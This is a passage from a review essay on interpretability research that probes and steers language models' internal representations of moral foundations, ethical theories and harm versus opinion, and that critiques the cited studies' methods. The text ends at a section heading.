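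The 68 cases also concern only the score that matches the direction. If pushing along the care direction made a model agree more with everything, its care score would rise too. Yu and colleagues partly address this problem in another experiment, where they built a direction running from authority to care and measured its effect on a questionnaire about personal values such as benevolence and tradition. Scoring subtracts the model's average rating, which removes any general tendency to agree. Across 14 models and six values, 64 of the 84 shifts went the way the theory predicts. However, two of the six values are summaries that overlap with the others, and the results varied widely between models. Only four models moved as predicted on a question about political views, and those four also did so on all six values. Base Mistral-7B moved as predicted on none of the six.

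Steering with sparse features worked at least as well. The researchers added up the ten features closest to each foundation's direction and steered along the sum, which gave a steeper slope than the original direction in 17 of 20 cases. This helped most with authority in the tuned Llama-3.1-8B, where the original direction had less than a fifth of the care direction's effect. But in that model the sparse version lowered general-knowledge accuracy by up to 3.45 points, compared with 0.6 for the original, so some of the extra effect may come from disturbing the model more.

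Andersen and Dichas had less success with a Norwegian version of an earlier questionnaire. Three of their six models failed an attention check based on two control items with obvious answers. Some of the models that failed still had average scores close to those of people, because their answers varied little and stayed near the middle of the scale, where the human averages also happened to be. Qwen3-8B passed with a probability of 99% when 1 meant "low" but only 30% when the researchers reversed the scale, which suggests that it was responding to the digits more than to their meaning. The researchers also steered models at one fixed layer, along a direction taken from a single pair of prompts. This made the profile flatter and did not move any single foundation on its own.

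Their steering method was much cruder than one based on hundreds of scenarios and a search over layers, so the two papers don't contradict each other. The attention check and the reversed scale would still be worth applying to the 68 cases, because the MFQ-2 scores also come from digit probabilities.

### The angles between six probes

Reblitz-Richardson used smaller models and directly examined how the foundations' directions relate to one another. The main model was OLMo-2 1B, a base model with 16 layers and 2,048 numbers per activation. At each layer, Reblitz-Richardson trained six linear probes, one for each of the five foundations and one for liberty. Each was trained to distinguish moral sentences from neutral ones matched for length, structure and topic. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote all the sentences.

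The cosine of the angle between two of these probes' directions, each scaled to length 1, is u₁·u₂. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. All six directions would coincide, with cosines near 1, if the model only detected that a text is about morality, and the cosines would be near 0 if the foundations had nothing in common. The average cosine over all pairs was about 0.26 at the middle layers, and every pair's cosine was positive, so the model seems to represent the foundations separately but with a shared component.

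To check whether any six probes would look like this, the paper reports six more, trained in the same way on matched pairs for sentiment, formality, grammaticality, tense, number and topic. Their average cosine similarity was 0.013. The gap is far too large to be chance, but the comparison is too easy because loyalty and authority belong to one subject, while tense and topic are unrelated. Six related non-moral concepts, such as six kinds of illness, would be a stricter test. Reblitz-Richardson notes that a control set of emotionally charged but non-moral texts is also missing, and leaves open whether the shared component is moral or emotional.

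The cosine between two directions also depends heavily on the comparison text. When the six non-moral concepts were all contrasted with one common pool of neutral sentences, their average cosine rose from 0.013 to 0.53, higher than the moral figure. A cosine between two moral directions therefore means little unless we know what text each was contrasted with.

### Thirty-two pairs for 2,049 parameters

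Each probe has 2,048 weights and a constant, fitted to 32 pairs of sentences. Classifying these 64 sentences imposes at most 64 conditions on 2,049 parameters, which leaves at least 1,985 degrees of freedom. Many different directions therefore separate the training sentences perfectly, and the one that training produces depends partly on which sentences were in the set and how the fitting proceeded. High accuracy doesn't remove this problem. Every foundation's probe classified all 16 test sentences correctly at some layer, but a probe with a true accuracy of 79% could plausibly do the same.

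Reblitz-Richardson measured the instability by drawing 32 pairs at random from the original 32, with repeats allowed, and retraining the probe. Over 200 rounds, the new directions had an average cosine with the original of about 0.80 to 0.85 from the middle layers onwards. This is limited evidence of stability, because a cosine of 0.8 is an angle of 37 degrees and each redrawn set contains only sentences from the original.

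Noise of this sort makes directions look more separate than they are. Suppose each estimated direction has a cosine of c with the one that unlimited data would give, and that the errors are independent. Then

measured cosine ≈ c² × true cosine

If c were 0.7, a measured 0.26 would correspond to a true value of about 0.53. The foundations would still be distinct, but much less so. Noise would reduce the measured similarity between non-moral probes in the same proportion, so it doesn't explain why the moral probes have more in common.

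A check with OLMo-2 7B gave a more worrying result. Reblitz-Richardson estimated the directions again from 30 published scenarios, five per foundation, and compared them with directions from the original sentences, using mean differences for both. The cosine similarity between the two versions of the same foundation was only 0.07 to 0.21, while different foundations within the original set had an average similarity of 0.41 by the same method. The "care" direction from one dataset was therefore more similar to that dataset's "fairness" direction than to the other dataset's "care" direction. Five scenarios are very few, and Reblitz-Richardson interprets any agreement between independent datasets as encouraging. But the low similarity is at least a reason to doubt that either dataset has identified the model's own direction for care, especially since Yu and colleagues built their directions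 from the same family of published scenarios.

*The Straight and Narrow* (2026) probed for moral foundations in English and Chinese and found that the two languages' moral subspaces overlap in the middle layers but are not identical.

### Neither one dimension nor five

Both papers find more than one moral direction, but neither finds the two clusters that Moral Foundations Theory predicts. Reblitz-Richardson tested whether foundations in the same predicted cluster were more alike than foundations in different clusters, and compared the result with every other way of splitting the six foundations into two groups of three. There are only ten splits in total, so the lowest possible p-value was 1/10, and the test could not have reached the usual significance threshold of 0.05. It therefore can't show that the clusters are absent. But the predicted split never ranked higher than fourth at any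 layer of the main model, so the results don't support the clusters either.

Yu and colleagues measured how well they could separate each pair of foundations in all 14 models. Put beside the Norwegian survey, the two sets of results agree with each other better than with the respondents:

| Pair | Correlation among respondents | Cosine at layer 7, Reblitz-Richardson | Separation, Yu and colleagues |
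|---|---|---|---|
| Loyalty and authority | 0.67 | 0.33 | Small in all 14 models (0.06 to 0.27) |
| Care and fairness | 0.61 | 0.26 | Larger than for fairness and authority in 12 of 14 |
| Fairness and authority | 0.08 | 0.29 | Smaller than for care and fairness in 12 of 14 |
| Sanctity and authority | 0.65 | 0.30 | Usually large; sanctity stands apart from the rest in 12 of 14 |

The loyalty and authority directions are close in both papers, and fairness is nearer to authority than to care. Care and sanctity are the outliers. Reblitz-Richardson reports that these two often fall into the same cluster and suggests that both involve protecting something vulnerable. But in the three layers for which the paper gives every cosine, care and sanctity were less similar than the average pair. They may cluster together mainly because neither is close to the other directions. Differences between cosines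 such as 0.26 and 0.29 are tiny given the noise, so the agreement with the larger study is better evidence for the pattern.

The mismatch with the survey does not refute the theory, because survey correlations and distances in a model measure different things. A correlation of 0.67 means that people who care about loyalty also tend to care about authority, whereas a small distance in a model means that texts about the two resemble each other. Either could be true without the other. A correlation also requires many respondents who differ, and a single model provides only one set of answers.

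Yu and colleagues conclude that their five directions support a pluralist view of morality over a harm-based one. This seems premature. Schein and Gray can accept that betrayal and desecration are different subjects, because their claim is about why people condemn them. A model needs different states for arson and perjury to predict what comes next in a story, even if every writer it learned from condemned both for the harm they do. A fairer test would measure acts from all five foundations along a direction for perceived harm, then check whether adding the foundation directions improves predictions of how wrong the model rates each act. The paper's list of limitations leaves open how its directions relate to the harm theory.

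The foundations are not the main way moral texts differ inside a model. When Reblitz-Richardson grouped the activations of OLMo-2 7B without using the labels, the groups' agreement with the foundations was at most 0.03, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. A probe can extract information about the foundations from the activations, but someone who didn't already know the theory would not have discovered it there.

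### What a shifted answer can show

Raising the care direction makes most of these models give higher ratings to care items. This could happen because the direction tracks whether a text describes suffering, so that raising it makes the model process the item as if more suffering were at stake. But ratings would also rise if the direction were insensitive to suffering and only made the model more likely to endorse moral claims about it. In the example of Tom's car, raising the state that tracked harm had nearly the same effect on blame as raising the state that tracked tone. The questionnaire is a weaker test than that one because it measures only ratings, not advice or refusals.

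The direction might also change whom the model is writing as. Respondents to moral questionnaires report their own views, and a model can answer as many different people. Andersen and Dichas changed the scores substantially just by describing a persona in the prompt. In Gemma 4, switching from a persona based on care and fairness to one based on the binding foundations shifted the scores for the two clusters by a combined 32.6 points out of a possible 60. If steering the activations has a similar effect, the direction represents a speaker's values, and the model may not rely on it when deciding what to do for a user.

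Some evidence goes beyond ratings. In OLMo-2 7B, Reblitz-Richardson removed each foundation's direction while the model continued a text, and this disturbed continuations about that foundation more than others. Adding the direction also had a selective effect, which grew with the amount added. Reblitz-Richardson calls these checks preliminary because they included no comparison with a random direction and the largest effects came from additions far outside the normal range. The checks also measured only how the model writes about morality. To test whether a care direction guides conduct, a researcher would have to steer with it and see whether the model agrees to write Tom's next advertisement. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how their steering affects refusals.

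## Whether models separate rules, consequences and virtues

Two people can agree that betrayal and cruelty are wrong but disagree about why. An ethical theory is a general account of what makes acts wrong. Suppose Ana has promised to keep a colleague's secret. An act utilitarian, a Kantian deontologist and a virtue ethicist would all advise her to keep it, but for different reasons. The utilitarian judges acts by the welfare they produce, and objects to revealing the secret because it would hurt the colleague. The deontologist judges acts by the rules they follow, and objects to breaking the promise. The virtue ethicist starts from good character, and objects that a loyal person would keep quiet.

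Changing a single fact can make the theories give different verdicts. If telling the story would save someone from a serious injury, an act utilitarian will say Ana should tell it, while a strict Kantian may still object. If Ana never made the promise but everyone's welfare stays the same, only the Kantian has a reason to change the verdict. A model that represents act utilitarianism would therefore need a state that makes its verdict respond to the first change but not the second, however the text is worded. A state that responds to words like "outcomes" and "duty" shows only that the model detects the vocabulary.

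Vocabulary is a poor guide to which moral theory is being applied, because the theories share it. Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin (2024) point out in *Is ETHICS about ethics?* that every major theory has room for rules, consequences and character traits. A rule utilitarian, for example, wants people to follow rules, but chooses the rules by their effects on welfare. The theories differ in which of these they use to explain the others.

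A model's stated reasons don't settle the matter either. In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025), which used over 600 trolley problems, advanced models gave more deontological reasons in balanced scenarios and more consequentialist ones in imbalanced scenarios. The models may have reached their verdicts another way and then picked a justification to suit the case. Sometimes the prompt limits which theories a model can cite. In *Where Paths Split* (2026), Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci required models to begin their reason with "From a [ethical framework] perspective" and allowed only deontology or utilitarianism.

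### The five parts of ETHICS

Much of the research on this question uses ETHICS, a benchmark that Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*. It has over 130,000 examples, mostly written by paid online workers in the United States, Canada and Great Britain. The examples are meant to be clear-cut, so the benchmark contains no dilemmas. Each of its five parts has its own format. The table also gives the questions that Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026) added in *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*.

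| Part | What each example contains | What the label records | Added question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice | A reason for treating someone differently, or a claim that someone deserves something | Whether the reason or claim is reasonable | "Is this scenario just?" |
| Virtue | A short scene and a character trait | Whether the trait fits the person's behaviour | "Does this behavior reflect this trait?" |
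| Deontology | A request and an excuse, or a role and a supposed duty | Whether the excuse or duty is reasonable | "Should this scenario occur?" |
| Utilitarianism | Two scenes | Which one is more pleasant | "Which is preferable?" |
| Commonsense | A first-person account of an act | Whether the act is clearly wrong | "Is this morally acceptable?" |

None of these tasks requires the theory it is named after. A utilitarian can tell that a customer who knowingly keeps too much change is dishonest, and a Kantian can tell that eating a sour apple is more pleasant than eating detergent. Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin also relabelled 100 random examples from each of the virtue, deontology and utilitarianism parts. They disagreed with 19% of the utilitarian labels and found that 18% of the deontology examples required only knowledge of what is physically possible.

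### Testing a probe on another theory's examples

Xu and colleagues studied six models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. For each part of ETHICS, they trained linear probes to predict the correct answer from the activation at the prompt's last token. In Llama-3.3-70B, the probes reached about 95% accuracy on virtue and 84% on utilitarianism. The researchers then tested each probe on the other four parts, using a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. The deontology probe scored 0.67 on virtue, while the commonsense probe scored 0.51 on justice, close to chance.

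We would expect uneven transfer between these five tasks even if the model had only one moral dimension. They argue that with a single good-or-bad dimension, the probes should have transferred about equally well everywhere, but the labels don't all record goodness. For the customer who keeps the change, the correct answer is "yes" for "dishonest" and "no" for "honest". A probe that detected wrongness perfectly would give both examples the same reading and get one of them wrong.

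Another, simpler explanation for the deontology probe's success on virtue may be that both tasks involve judging whether two pieces of text fit together, an excuse with a request or a trait with a scene. The score of 0.67 is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the test examples are matches. ETHICS gives each virtue scene one trait that fits and four that don't, so in the original proportions, always answering "no" would score 0.80.

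Xu and colleagues next asked whether a model gives less stable answers when its deontology and utilitarianism probes disagree. They measured conflict as

C = |p_d − p_u| × min(c_d, c_u)

where p_d and p_u are the two probes' probabilities, and each probe's confidence is c = 2|p − 0.5|. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a conflict score of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. With 0.9 and 0.4, the score is only 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, because the second probe is unsure. The researchers took scenarios from the top and bottom quarters of the scores, sampled ten answers to each, and measured how evenly the answers split between options A and B.

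Conflict correlated with unstable answers at 0.36 in Mistral-7B, 0.32 in Llama-3.3-70B and 0.29 in Qwen2.5-7B. These correlations account for only 8% to 13% of the variation, and leaving out the middle half of the scores tends to inflate them. Differences between the probes' outputs also may not reflect a moral conflict. The utilitarianism probe was trained to identify the more pleasant of two scenes, so its output has no obvious meaning when the example contains an excuse for not walking a dog.

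### Paraphrases and answer letters

In further checks run after submission and reported in the paper's limitations section, Xu and colleagues reworded the test scenarios without changing their meaning. The probes' predictions for the new versions correlated only weakly with those for the originals, so the probes had learned partly from the wording of the benchmark.

Steering along the probes' directions changed how often the models chose A over B but did not make their ethical judgements more accurate. Accuracy is an odd measure here, since a constant push towards "acceptable" would correct some answers and spoil others even if the direction were exactly right. The shift between letters is a more serious problem, because the probes may partly have been detecting which letter the model was about to choose. Every prompt ended by asking for A or B, and the probes used the activation from just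 before the answer. Swapping the meanings of the letters would test this, because a direction for the verdict should still push towards "acceptable", whichever letter stands for it.

Preliminary analysis suggests that harder or more ambiguous scenarios may cause both conflict and instability, and the researchers have not yet controlled for difficulty. The correlation between the two still stands, but there is little support for the explanation that rival theories compete inside the model.

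Xu and colleagues think that the findings about the transfer pattern and the layers at which accuracy rises still hold as descriptions. This is reasonable if the findings describe how probes behave on the five parts of ETHICS. The results don't show that the models represent five ethical theories or rule out a single good-or-bad dimension.

These failures point to a standard for any moral probe:

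- **Paraphrase:** Its reading should stay the same when the wording changes and the morally relevant facts don't.
- **Transfer:** It should work on a dataset with different authors and a different template.
- **Effect on the verdict:** Steering along its direction should change which acts the model judges acceptable, however the model has to express the answer, and by more than a random push of the same size does.

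A probe for an ethical theory has to meet a stricter version of the last condition, because steering the model towards "acceptable" in general would also change its verdicts. Steering towards utilitarianism should make the verdicts depend more on welfare, which would be clearest in cases where welfare and rules conflict.

### Rule questions and outcome questions

Shi (2026), in *Rule vs. Consequence*, separated the framing of a question from its answer. Some questions ask whether an act is acceptable given a rule, and others ask whether an act is acceptable "considering the outcomes and effects on those involved". Half the acts in each framing are acceptable, which gives four groups of 180 training examples. The examples come from ETHICS and two other collections of everyday moral situations.

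In Qwen2.5-7B, one direction correlated with the framing at 0.90 and with the verdict at only 0.03. A second direction correlated with the verdict at 0.86 and with the framing at 0.02. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B gave similar results. The balanced design accounts for only part of this separation, because when framing and verdict are uncorrelated, a direction that correlates with the framing at 0.90 can't correlate with the verdict at more than about 0.44.

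The more important question is whether the first direction represents a style of moral reasoning or the wording of the template. Shi's probe scored 100% on test questions that used the original templates, but so did classifiers that saw only the questions' individual words or word pairs. On 32 newly written questions, the word-based classifiers fell to 50% and 44%, and the probe fell to 59%. The probe got 19 answers right, and random guessing would do at least as well about one time in five. A simple list of keywords scored 75%.

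Transfer between sources gave similar results. When Shi left out one source during training and tested on it, accuracy was 90% to 100% for three sources but 52% for ETHICS deontology. The template for that source may partly explain the low accuracy. Both framings open with "Given that", followed by the excuse. In the consequence version, the question is whether the circumstances make the act acceptable "despite the general prohibition", with no mention of outcomes.

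Steering did affect verdicts. Moderate steering along the framing direction changed the log-odds of "acceptable" by 1.7 on average, compared with 0.8 and 0.6 for two random directions. But it is unclear whether steering raises or lowers the odds. For rule-framed questions about acceptable acts, Shi's main results show that stronger steering multiplied the odds of "acceptable" by about 7.6, while the layer-by-layer results for the same model, layer and strength show that it divided them by about 3. The paper does not explain the difference.

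Shi also wrote ten pairs of questions in which the rule and outcome framings call for opposite answers. In one pair, a doctor has a single dose of a drug, and a 70-year-old was on the waiting list before a child. The rule question adds that the doctor must follow the first-come-first-served rule, and the outcome question adds that treating the child would save about 60 more years of life. Steering corrected the model's answers to three of the ten rule questions and changed none of its answers to the outcome questions. Shi takes this as evidence that steering doesn't just push the model towards answering "acceptable", but acknowledges that the outcome answers may not have changed because the model was already confident in them. In that case, a general push could produce the same results. Each question also states the consideration that decides its answer, so a model could answer both correctly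 without favouring either theory.

Removing the directions had almost no selective effect on verdicts, though the model may have had other copies of the information. When the prompt didn't suggest a framing, the model's position along the first direction had no detectable relation to the kind of reasons it gave (a correlation of −0.06). Shi therefore claims only that the models are sensitive to how a question is framed.

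All three of Shi's models were instruction-tuned, which seems to matter. Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz found in *Decoded but Unused* that a base model already encoded how a prompt framed an event, but that this information had a causal effect on moral judgement only in the instruction-tuned version of the model.

### Theories that change from step to step

A model that reasons at length may draw on several ethical theories before it reaches a verdict. In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) had models reason in four steps: identify the issue, consider intentions and context, evaluate from multiple perspectives, and reach a judgement. A separate language model divided 100 points among five ethical theories for each step. The top-scoring theory changed in 55% to 58% of the moves from one step to the next, and stayed the same throughout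 in only 16% to 18% of answers.

These figures probably overstate how much the reasoning changes. The leading theory in a step typically received only about 35 of the 100 points, so a small difference in scoring can count as a switch. Human annotators' scores had an average cosine similarity of 0.86 with the scoring model's, but a scorer that gave every theory 20 points would have a similarity of 0.93 with a split of 35, 20, 15, 15 and 15. Unless the annotators' scores were much more lopsided than that, a scorer that couldn't tell the theories apart could have done about as well.

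Huang and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the five scores from the activation at the end of each step. They measured the error with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the predicted split matches the actual one:

D = Σ y_k log(y_k / ŷ_k)

Here y_k is theory k's share of the points and ŷ_k is the probe's prediction. In Llama-3.3-70B, the best layer was 63 of 81, with an error of 0.123, compared with 0.159 for predictions based only on the step number. In Qwen2.5-72B, the best layer was 17, with an error of 0.137, compared with 0.165 for the step number alone. The exact layers mean little, because 26 layers in Llama and 14 in Qwen were almost as good. Since the model has just written the step, a probe could also make these predictions from traces of words like "duty" and "benefit".

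The researchers also built a steering direction by subtracting the average activation for answers that switched theories from the average for answers that didn't. It is therefore a direction for consistency rather than for any one theory. They estimated that its effect was largest at layer 6 in Llama and layer 1 in Qwen, far from the layers where the probes did best. Steering at layers 6 and 1 reduced the estimated rate of switching by 6.7% and 8.9%, respectively.

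This mismatch is weaker evidence than it appears. To compare layers, Huang and colleagues added the direction to stored activations and checked how the probe's prediction changed, without running the rest of the model. They also used the direction from the best probing layer at every other layer, although models can encode the same property differently at different depths. The experiment therefore measures where a direction taken from one layer changes a probe's prediction. The researchers claim only that the best probing layer doesn't predict where steering will work, and they treat the estimated reductions as upper bounds.

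The models were steered while they wrote, but only at the layers where probes performed best. Before steering, answers that kept to one theory were slightly more accurate than answers that switched between theories. Steering widened this gap from 2.8 to 4.0 percentage points in Qwen, while in Llama a 1.3-point advantage became a 0.2-point disadvantage. The steered models ran at lower numerical precision than the unsteered ones, which could account for changes this small.

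### Kantian and utilitarian vectors

A steering vector named after one ethical theory may have the same effect as one named after a rival theory. Xu and Sun (2026) tested for this in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*. In three models, they built a Kantian vector by comparing activations under an instruction to apply Kantian ethics with activations under a neutral instruction. They built a utilitarian vector in the same way. Another language model scored every answer from 0 to 1 on how strongly it applied each theory.

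Written instructions separated the theories clearly. Asking for one theory raised its score and lowered the other's, and the two changes differed by 0.75 to 1 point. The vectors, however, moved both scores together. On average, a theory's score was less than 1/12 of a point higher with its own vector than with the other theory's, and some pairs of vectors produced identical answers.

The reason is visible in the vectors themselves. Any two vectors can be written as a shared part s and a difference d:

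v_Kant = s + d and v_util = s − d

The difference made up only 5% to 8% of each vector's squared length. The rest, which the vectors shared, resembled the effect of asking the model to apply some ethical framework without naming one. The same method did work for tone, where vectors for optimism and pessimism each shifted answers in the intended direction.

*How Do LLMs Distinguish Normative Ethical Frameworks Internally?* reports a similar result for 13 models and six moral systems. Each system had its own direction, but one system's direction could substitute for another's when the researchers intervened.

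Shi's framing direction avoids part of this problem because it contrasts rules with consequences directly, which cancels much of what they share. Xu and Sun also tested this kind of direction. At its natural strength, it produced about a tenth of the separation that instructions did, no more than a random direction. Stronger pushes produced 25% to 40% of that separation before the answers deteriorated, compared with at most an eighth for a random direction. Some information about the choice between theories therefore lies along a direction, though Xu and Sun scored only the reasons in the answers, not the verdicts.

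In their most informative experiment, they gave the model a neutral prompt and replaced the last token's activation at every layer with the one the model computes when told to apply a moral theory. The next word matched what the instruction would have produced, but the full answer showed at most a tenth of the instruction's effect. The model apparently keeps drawing on the words of the instruction as it writes. Xu and colleagues, Shi, and Huang and colleagues all looked for theories at the last token of a prompt or reasoning step, which may be the wrong place.

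## Whether a moral direction tracks harm, human opinion or moral truth

Suppose a probe for wrongness works on reworded cases, transfers to a new dataset, and yields a direction that changes a model's verdicts under steering. It still learned from labels that people supplied. A rater who marks "He read her diary" as wrong is reacting to what the act did to her and giving an opinion, and may also be getting a moral fact right. At least three hypotheses therefore fit a successful probe:

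- **Harm:** the state follows natural features of the act, such as suffering. A natural feature is one that people can describe without moral words and study empirically.
- **Opinion:** the state follows what people would say about the act.
- **Moral truth:** the state follows whether the act is wrong, whatever anyone says about it.

People mostly condemn harmful acts, and most of the acts they condemn are probably wrong. A probe trained on ordinary examples could therefore score equally well whether its direction tracks harm, human opinion or moral truth.

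### What the labels record

Researchers often treat the raters' answers as the correct ones. LaCroix and Luccioni (2022) object to this in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*. Their main example is the Moral Machine Experiment, an online survey that asked people whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. A researcher could score a model by how often it agrees with the average respondent, but a high score wouldn't show that a car ought to do what the respondents say.

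Their broader argument runs as follows:

1. A benchmark compares a model's answers with a ground truth.
2. A benchmark for ethics therefore needs moral facts, and people must be able to find out what they are.
3. Philosophers disagree about whether there are any moral facts.
4. So anyone who builds such a benchmark takes a contested claim for granted.

LaCroix and Luccioni add that if moral realism is false, there is no ground truth and nothing to measure. That follows from Mackie's error theory and Ayer's emotivism, but not from every form of anti-realism. A quasi-realist like Blackburn would say that "Torturing people for fun is wrong" is true, and can mark a model down for denying it. LaCroix and Luccioni also recommend talking about values instead of ethics and saying whose values they are, which is advice that doesn't depend on their claim about realism. For a probe, that means describing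 the labels as the judgements of particular raters.

They also argue that a moral benchmark would fail even if moral facts existed, because no dataset covers all the rare situations that a deployed system will encounter. Probes have a similar problem. Cases where harm and opinion differ are fairly rare in ordinary text, so a probe's training set will contain few examples that could show which one the probe tracks.

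### Supervenience

Most philosophers accept that moral properties supervene on natural ones, which means that two acts can't differ morally without also differing in some natural respect. If it was wrong for Tom to sell his car and fine for Ana to sell hers, something else must differ between the sales, such as the state of the brakes or what the seller knew. Write N(x) for a complete natural description of an act x, and M(x) for whether it is wrong. Then

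if N(x) = N(y), then M(x) = M(y)

and so there is some function f for which M(x) = f(N(x)).

Suppose that only three features matter: whether an act harms someone, whether that person consented, and whether the act breaks a promise. Suppose also that an act is wrong exactly when it harms someone without consent or breaks a promise. Five of the eight possible combinations are then wrong. A state that is high for those five and low for the other three tracks wrongness perfectly, but it also tracks "harm without consent, or a broken promise", which contains no moral words. Any state that tracked moral truth would likewise track some pattern of natural features, though in real life the pattern could be far too complicated to write down.

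Even someone who rejects supervenience has to accept the similar claim that identical descriptions produce identical probe readings, because the text determines the model's activations. A difference in wrongness that made no difference to the text could not affect the probe.

Naturalist realists such as Boyd hold that wrongness is a natural pattern, in the way that water is H2O. If they are right, a state inside the model that tracks this pattern tracks wrongness, and the harm and moral-truth hypotheses may describe the same thing. Naturalists still have to say what the pattern is, and simple harm is a poor candidate, since surgery hurts people and is usually permissible. Non-naturalists hold that wrongness is a further property, distinct from the natural features that make acts wrong. On their view, a state could respond to exactly those features, and nothing in the activations would reveal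 wrongness itself.

Supervenience also affects how to interpret *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (Dasdan, Shah and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave the model 54 moral prompts, including 31 variants of the trolley problem, in which a person can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. A platform called Transluce listed the model's unusually active neurons (single units in its feed-forward layers), with AI-written descriptions of what each responds to. The researchers counted a neuron as ethics-related if its description contained a word such as "moral", "harm" or "fairness", except for 88 neurons that they excluded by hand.

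About 5% of the listed neurons were ethics-related, whatever the type of prompt. Transluce also groups neurons with similar descriptions, and the largest group was never about ethics. Groups about situations and subject areas, such as railways, medicine and law, were two to three times as large as the ethics groups. For the standard trolley problem, the largest groups concerned medical and scientific terms (172 neurons), trains (113) and mathematics (110). The largest ethics group ranked eighth, with 77.

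These numbers don't show that ethics plays a small part in the model's verdicts, and Dasdan and colleagues don't claim they do. If moral properties depend on natural ones, a sound verdict about a trolley has to depend on facts about tracks, levers and numbers of people. Some of the leading groups are harder to connect to the verdict because they concern medicine, which the prompt doesn't mention. The study included no non-moral prompts, so we don't know whether 5% is high or low. The researchers also didn't alter any neurons to test what those neurons do.

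The rankings are more suggestive. Among the ten highest-scoring neurons for a trolley prompt, ethics-related ones were about four times as common as in the full list. That figure falls to about twice if one neuron, whose description mentions ethical dilemmas and saving people, isn't counted as ethics-related. The highest-ranked ethics-related neuron was typically third for the trolley variants, which contain almost no moral vocabulary, but 78th for a request to rank Haidt's moral foundations, which is full of it. Dasdan and colleagues conjecture that a concrete choice about harming people activates these neurons and that moral words alone do not. This would support the harm hypothesis over the idea that the neurons simply respond to moral vocabulary. However, each neuron's score covers the model's reply as well as the prompt, so moral words in the reply could have produced the high rankings.

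### Four hundred cases

To separate harm from opinion, a researcher needs cases in which they disagree. Imagine 400 short stories set on a sailing ship in 1800, with 100 of each kind:

| | The crew condemn it | The crew accept it |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | The cook poisons a rival's food (train) | The captain flogs a boy for spilling soup (test) |
| Harmless | A sailor whistles on deck (test) | A sailor mends a sail (train) |

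The researcher trains a probe on the 200 stories in which harm and opinion agree, so the labels fit both hypotheses. She then tests it on the other 200. If the probe tracks harm, it will classify the flogging as wrong but not the whistling, and if it tracks opinion, it will do the opposite. The stories should report the crew's views in neutral language, or the probe could succeed by detecting harsh words.

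Suppose the probe sides with harm in 160 of the 200 test stories and with opinion in 40. Chance alone would give about 100, give or take 14, so this split is no accident. It is tempting to conclude that the probe has found a harm direction with a bit of noise, but the numbers allow a good deal more opinion than that. Say that harm adds a to a story's score, the crew's condemnation adds b, and scores also vary randomly with standard deviation σ. If the cut-off is halfway between the two training groups, then

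share of test stories that follow harm = Φ((a − b) / 2σ)

accuracy on new stories where harm and opinion agree = Φ((a + b) / 2σ)

where Φ gives the proportion of a normal distribution that lies below a value. A share of 80% means that (a − b)/2σ is 0.84. If the probe is also 99% accurate where harm and opinion agree, (a + b)/2σ is 2.33. Adding and subtracting gives a = 3.17σ and b = 1.49σ, so the crew's opinion moves the score almost half as much as harm does. An 80 to 20 split the other way would give the same result with harm and opinion swapped.

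The researcher should also look at the two test groups separately. The 160 stories in which the probe matched harm could be 80 from each group, or all 100 of the harmful stories and 60 of the harmless ones. In the second case, the probe would flag every harmful act and also 40 harmless acts that the crew dislike. Someone who used it to monitor a model would catch the floggings but also get many false alarms about whistling. If the probe had instead matched opinion over harm by 80 to 20, the monitor would miss most of the harms that people have got used to.

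Even a 100 to 0 split shows only what the probe tracks. Harm and opinion always agree in the training stories, so any mixture of the two fits the labels, and the probe will tend to track whichever produces the larger difference in the activations. The model could represent both and base its verdicts on the one the probe doesn't track. A better experiment would train separate probes for harm and opinion on stories covering all four combinations of the two, then steer along each direction to see which changes the model's verdicts, advice and refusals.

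### Changing the era, the culture and the speaker

"Opinion" is also ambiguous, because the crew views flogging differently from most people writing today. A state might track the views of the people in the story, the character the model is playing, or the people who wrote the model's training text. Changing one detail at a time helps distinguish these possibilities.

Pock, Ye and Moore, in *LLMs grasp morality in concept*, cite American surveys from 1988 to 2021, over which public views of gay marriage changed substantially. A researcher could set the same wedding in each of those years. She could also move a harmless gesture to a country where people find it rude, or ask the model to answer as someone who approves of flogging. If everything else stays the same, the state's reading of how wrong the act is should change as follows:

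| If the state follows | Wedding in 1988 instead of 2021 | Gesture where people find it rude | Persona who approves of flogging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | No change | No change | No change |
| Opinion in the story's setting | Rises | Rises | No change |
| The persona's opinion | No change | No change | Falls |
| The opinion of today's writers | No change | No change | No change |

The changes must keep the amount of harm constant, which is hard to guarantee. For example, a rude gesture may humiliate someone, and a couple who married in 1988 may have suffered because of their marriage.

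The harm row and the row for today's writers are identical, so these variants can't show which of the two a state tracks. A test that could would need harmful acts that today's writers accept, or harmless acts that they condemn, with survey results to confirm those opinions. Researchers could also train two small models, one on old text and one on recent text, and give both the same stories. The harm in a story about flogging is the same for both models, so a state that tracks harm should give similar readings in each.

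Dasdan and colleagues' trolley prompts come close to one of these variants. Sixteen of them kept the choice between five deaths and one but changed who the people were. The model recommended pulling the lever when this would kill one wealthy person to save five homeless people, but not when it would kill one homeless person to save five wealthy people. Something besides the number of deaths seems to have affected its answers, but with only one answer per prompt, the difference could be chance. Where prompts name groups, it could also reflect caution that the model learned during tuning.

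Dogkas, in *Trustworthy AI and Mechanical Expressivism*, thinks no experiment is needed, because a language model only manipulates symbols and so can't track moral facts. On this view, its moral statements express the average of the human attitudes in its training data. But Othello-GPT also only manipulates symbols, and it tracks a board it has never seen, so whether a model's moral states follow opinion is a question for experiments like these. The claim about averages is also doubtful. Pock and colleagues point out that prompts can lead the same model to answer as a religious fundamentalist or as a libertarian, which requires it to have learned many sets of attitudes and not just their average.

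### Why no such design isolates moral truth

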